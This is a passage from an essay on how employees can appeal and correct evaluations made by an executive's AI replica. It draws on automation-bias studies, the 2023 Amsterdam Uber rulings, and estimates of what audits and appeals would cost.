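Comparing the executive's current verdicts with her anchor verdicts from before the launch would show that her judgment had moved towards the replica's, but not why. The replica might have persuaded her with a good argument, as a deputy might, or she might have just got used to its opinions. She may not know which happened, since the people in Wu's experiment gave confident reasons for choices they had never made.

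## How an evaluation can be challenged and corrected

Even a well-tested replica will misjudge some employees, so they need a way to challenge their evaluations. To appeal the score of 3 that kept him from being promoted, the hypothetical project lead has to know that a replica produced it, see what the replica based it on and be able to give his side. Someone with the power to change the score then has to consider what he says. If the score was wrong, the company has to correct both his record and the replica.

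### Notice, evidence and a chance to reply

When the company gives the programme manager his score, it should tell him that the chief operating officer's replica produced it and that the officer herself has not read his file. It should also give him a deadline for appealing and the name of the person who will hear the appeal. The company should not fill his job before the deadline passes, because it can't fairly take the job back from someone else if he wins.

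He should receive the replica's exact words and the file it read. A summary such as "needs to show more independence" would leave out the claim he can disprove, that he brings problems to the officer too quickly. He could see from the file that her instruction to report late deliveries is missing. He should also get the engineer's findings about what affected his score.

The company should not show the employee everything the replica retrieved. One passage came from a memo about a colleague who had privately asked to stay in her job. The person hearing the appeal can read that memo and tell him only that it concerned someone else's circumstances.

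A company may also want to keep its software secret. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this argument in April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Protecting trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. A company with a replica might struggle to meet this standard even if it wanted to, because nobody can directly read how much each part of a file affected a language model's score. Tests like the engineer's may be the nearest substitute.

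The project lead can now cite the officer's instruction and name two colleagues who heard her give it. He should be able to explain this to a person, who can then check it with the colleagues and the officer.

### Who should hear the appeal

The officer knows whether she gave the instruction and whether she minds that he followed it. But she may want to defend the rating, because withdrawing it means admitting that a groundless criticism went out under her name. In other cases she might want to disown a rating that accurately reflects her own behavior, such as her habit of turning down people who took parental leave.

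A senior manager from another division would have less at stake and could compare the project lead's work with the role description and the other candidates' work. That manager could judge whether the project lead deserves a 4 but could not know what the officer thinks of him.

The company can ask the officer whether she would have given the same reason as her replica, and ask the independent reviewer what rating the evidence supports. The officer writes down her own view of the employee's file before she sees the replica's. The reviewer has the final say on the rating.

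| | The evidence supports the rating | The evidence does not support the rating |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer shares the replica's view** | The rating stands, and she explains it herself | The reviewer changes the rating and tells her why |
| **The officer does not share it** | The rating may stand as the company's own, without her name or the replica's reason | The company withdraws both the rating and the reason |

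The officer confirms that she gave the instruction and never thought the employee reported problems too quickly, so the remark has to be removed. The reviewer still has to assess his work to settle his score, because a 3 could be right for reasons the replica never mentioned, and the 4 he got from another base model doesn't show which score is right.

The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule a rating issued in the chief operating officer's name. At the hospital equipment company, the reviewer should probably answer to the chief executive for these decisions. If the replica represents the chief executive, the reviewer should answer to the board.

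### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

A reviewer who can change a score may still fail to do so when it matters. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Without AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some people's choices followed the AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor. However, the candidates were about equally qualified by design, so participants had little reason to resist the AI. A reviewer who had just heard the project lead's explanation would have more reason to disagree with it.

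Professionals do not necessarily do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with either fair or biased AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they were clearly not approving everything automatically, but they were no more likely to reject the advice when it was biased.

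Official rules often assume that human reviewers can catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Under policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, reviewers should generally have the authority to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. But in the research, people who could overrule an algorithm often did so in the wrong cases. Explanations could make them trust wrong recommendations more, and they still deferred to automated systems after training. Some official guidance also treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the review isn't real. A company that adopted this test could encourage reviewers to change accurate ratings just to look independent.

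Other studies are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested how well people could check whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI alone outperformed unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with it caught most of its mistakes and outperformed it on most requirements. Each requirement was a fairly specific question. A reviewer might similarly find it easier to check whether anything in the project lead's file supports the replica's criticism than to decide whether he is "ready to lead".

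Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works. The AI's candidate lists were less gender-balanced than those of recruiters who searched without it. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched the database themselves. The recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result, and a gender-balanced list may not contain the best candidates. Still, these recruiters could look for people the AI had missed, not just approve or reject its list. A reviewer of an evaluation can similarly look for evidence that isn't in the file.

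How a company presents the replica's rating could also matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they were negative and seen first. They had much less effect on people who had already read the reviews themselves. A replica's low rating could have a similar effect, so the reviewer should read the file and write down a provisional score before seeing the rating.

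Showing the replica's reasons with its score might make the reviewer more likely to rely too heavily on the score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI's verdict when they also saw its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two opposing AI verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance. The company could have another model write a case for a 4 and give the reviewer both arguments.

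This might not be enough in hard cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

### What the Amsterdam court made of Uber's reviewers

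One of the 2023 Amsterdam cases depended on whether human reviewers had played a real part in the decisions. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond what the software had found.

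The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" for three of the drivers, according to a translation in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) by Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that supported the drivers. The reviewers worked in Krakow, Uber had not made their qualifications clear, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The fourth driver had been to a personal interview before Uber closed the account, and the court accepted that a human had probably been involved. A lower court had accepted what Uber said about its reviewers, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The other two cases, one against each company, concerned drivers' access to information rather than dismissals.

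An interview gives the employee a chance to mention something the software missed, though it doesn't prove that the decision was right. It is also much easier to prove that an interview took place than to prove what a reviewer was thinking. The hospital equipment company should record who heard the project lead's appeal, what they read and whom they spoke to, and count how often appeals change a rating. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom Uber's risk team spoke to before making a final decision.

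The court held that the right to an explanation under EU data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the court's interpretation, a company where a person genuinely made the decision about the project lead could owe him less of an explanation than a company that left the decision entirely to software. The EU's AI Act should partly close this gap when its duties for high-risk systems apply.

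Drivers have also waited years for legal remedies. In 2020, more than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation about automated deactivations and other matters. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million over the deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies included human review, Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The project lead needs an answer before someone else gets the job, so the company's own appeal process should take days or weeks.

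### Correcting the record and the replica

If the reviewer gives the project lead a 4, the company should promote him or, if it has already filled the job, offer him the next one and make up the lost pay. It should also mark the original evaluation as withdrawn and send the correction to everyone who received the original, because a manager's development plan for him may already include the remark about bringing problems too quickly.

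The company also needs to remove the evaluation from any archive the replica can search. Otherwise, the replica could retrieve its own criticism next year and repeat it as if the officer had written it.

Adding the officer's missing instruction to the archive would probably stop the replica's complaint about reporting problems, but the engineer's test suggests that the replica would still give a 3 and cite another reason. The engineers have to compare its scores with the officer's own on other files to find out whether it is too strict with everybody. In the meantime, the personnel department should not use the replica's scores. It should also look for other employees who received the same criticism and reopen their evaluations without waiting for them to appeal.

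### Appeals and random audits

Suppose the replica produces 1,000 evaluations a year. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Reviewing 50 appeals at the same pace would take about 8 hours.

A proper appeal takes longer than ten minutes, because the reviewer has to read the file, talk to the employee and perhaps call witnesses. At two hours each, 50 appeals would take 100 hours. That is still less time than it would take to spend ten minutes on every evaluation, and the people who appealed would get a much better hearing.

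But appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone reports. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 evaluations are seriously wrong and 20 of the affected employees appeal. Even if the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, 80 mistakes remain. Some of those employees will be afraid to challenge an evaluation with the chief operating officer's name on it, and others will believe what the replica told them. Those who got an undeserved 5 have no reason to appeal, although their scores may have kept a colleague from being promoted.

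The company should therefore audit a random sample as well. Checking 100 evaluations at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours and would turn up around ten mistakes, if the auditors recognised them. Correcting these would directly help only about ten people, but the audit would also show that roughly a tenth of all evaluations were wrong, give or take sampling error, whereas the appeals had suggested 2%. If several of the mistakes were alike, the company could look for the same problem in the evaluations it had not checked.

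Auditors may become less careful as the replica improves. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters who received high-quality AI advice did worse than inexperienced ones, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". To check for this, the company can slip a few files with known mistakes into each audit and count how many the auditors catch.

Appeals and audits would leave about 850 evaluations unchecked by any person. Where the law requires a human to take part in each decision, the company has to arrange that separately.

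### Safeguards that workers and managers have proposed

Participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops wanted a protected right to ask for a human, but they disagreed about which meetings needed a human. A vice president thought a clone could handle all onboarding sessions because they were repetitive, whereas a worker early in her career wanted a real person for those sessions.

Employees may also be afraid to claim such a right. It would be safer for the company to decide in advance that a person will always conduct certain meetings, such as appeals, promotion interviews and regular one-to-ones, so that nobody has to ask.

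Some participants wanted to limit clones by levels of autonomy, like those for self-driving cars. One manager imagined setting the range of decisions her clone could approve, with anything else referred to her. This could work well for evaluation, where a replica might comment freely on a draft but refer any question about someone's conduct or promotion to its principal. Another manager suggested labelling clones by rank, so that staff could ignore one without a "Gold" label but would have to obey any command from one with it. Employees would at least know which clones they had to obey, but a replica that had earned its label by approving travel requests could still be bad at judging people.

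One worker proposed that a third party or a union could organise collective appeals. The Uber cases support this, because a union and a campaign group backed the drivers in Amsterdam, and the French drivers complained together. A union could also notice that six project leads had received the same criticism, which none of them would know alone. Where there is no union, elected staff representatives could do this if the company gave them access to anonymised evaluations. An outside reviewer paid by the company might hesitate to rule against it, so staff representatives should help choose the reviewer.

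Workers also wanted access to the data used to train a clone. At the hospital equipment company, that access would expose three years of the officer's messages and her memos about other people. An independent reviewer could instead inspect them on an employee's behalf.

The workers' most ambitious proposal was a veto. One participant predicted that workers would try to manipulate any veto and that managers would use it to gain control. If employees could veto their own ratings, few low ratings would stand. A more workable rule would suspend a rating under appeal until a person decides the appeal. The project lead could then stop the replica's rating of 3 from deciding his promotion, but he could not choose his own score.

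### Whether this costs too much

A replica can still save an executive time after all this checking. Suppose she would otherwise spend half an hour on each of 1,000 evaluations, or 500 hours in all. Appeals and audits would take about 117 hours, mostly of other people's time. Her own part in the appeals, at 15 minutes each, would add 12.5 hours, and testing the replica before launch, as described earlier, would take her another 62.5. The total is about 192 hours in the first year, well under half of the 500 hours saved.

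The saving depends on how many people appeal. If 200 employees appealed instead of 50, the hearings alone would take 400 hours and the replica would save almost nothing. That many appeals would be a good reason to doubt the replica's ratings, though the company might be tempted to discourage appeals instead.

Informal feedback needs far fewer safeguards than formal evaluations. An employee who disagrees with a comment on a slide deck can ignore it, or press a button that sends the comment to the person accountable for the replica. An executive with only 100 formal evaluations to write should write them herself, because she could finish them in 50 hours and testing a replica would take her longer.
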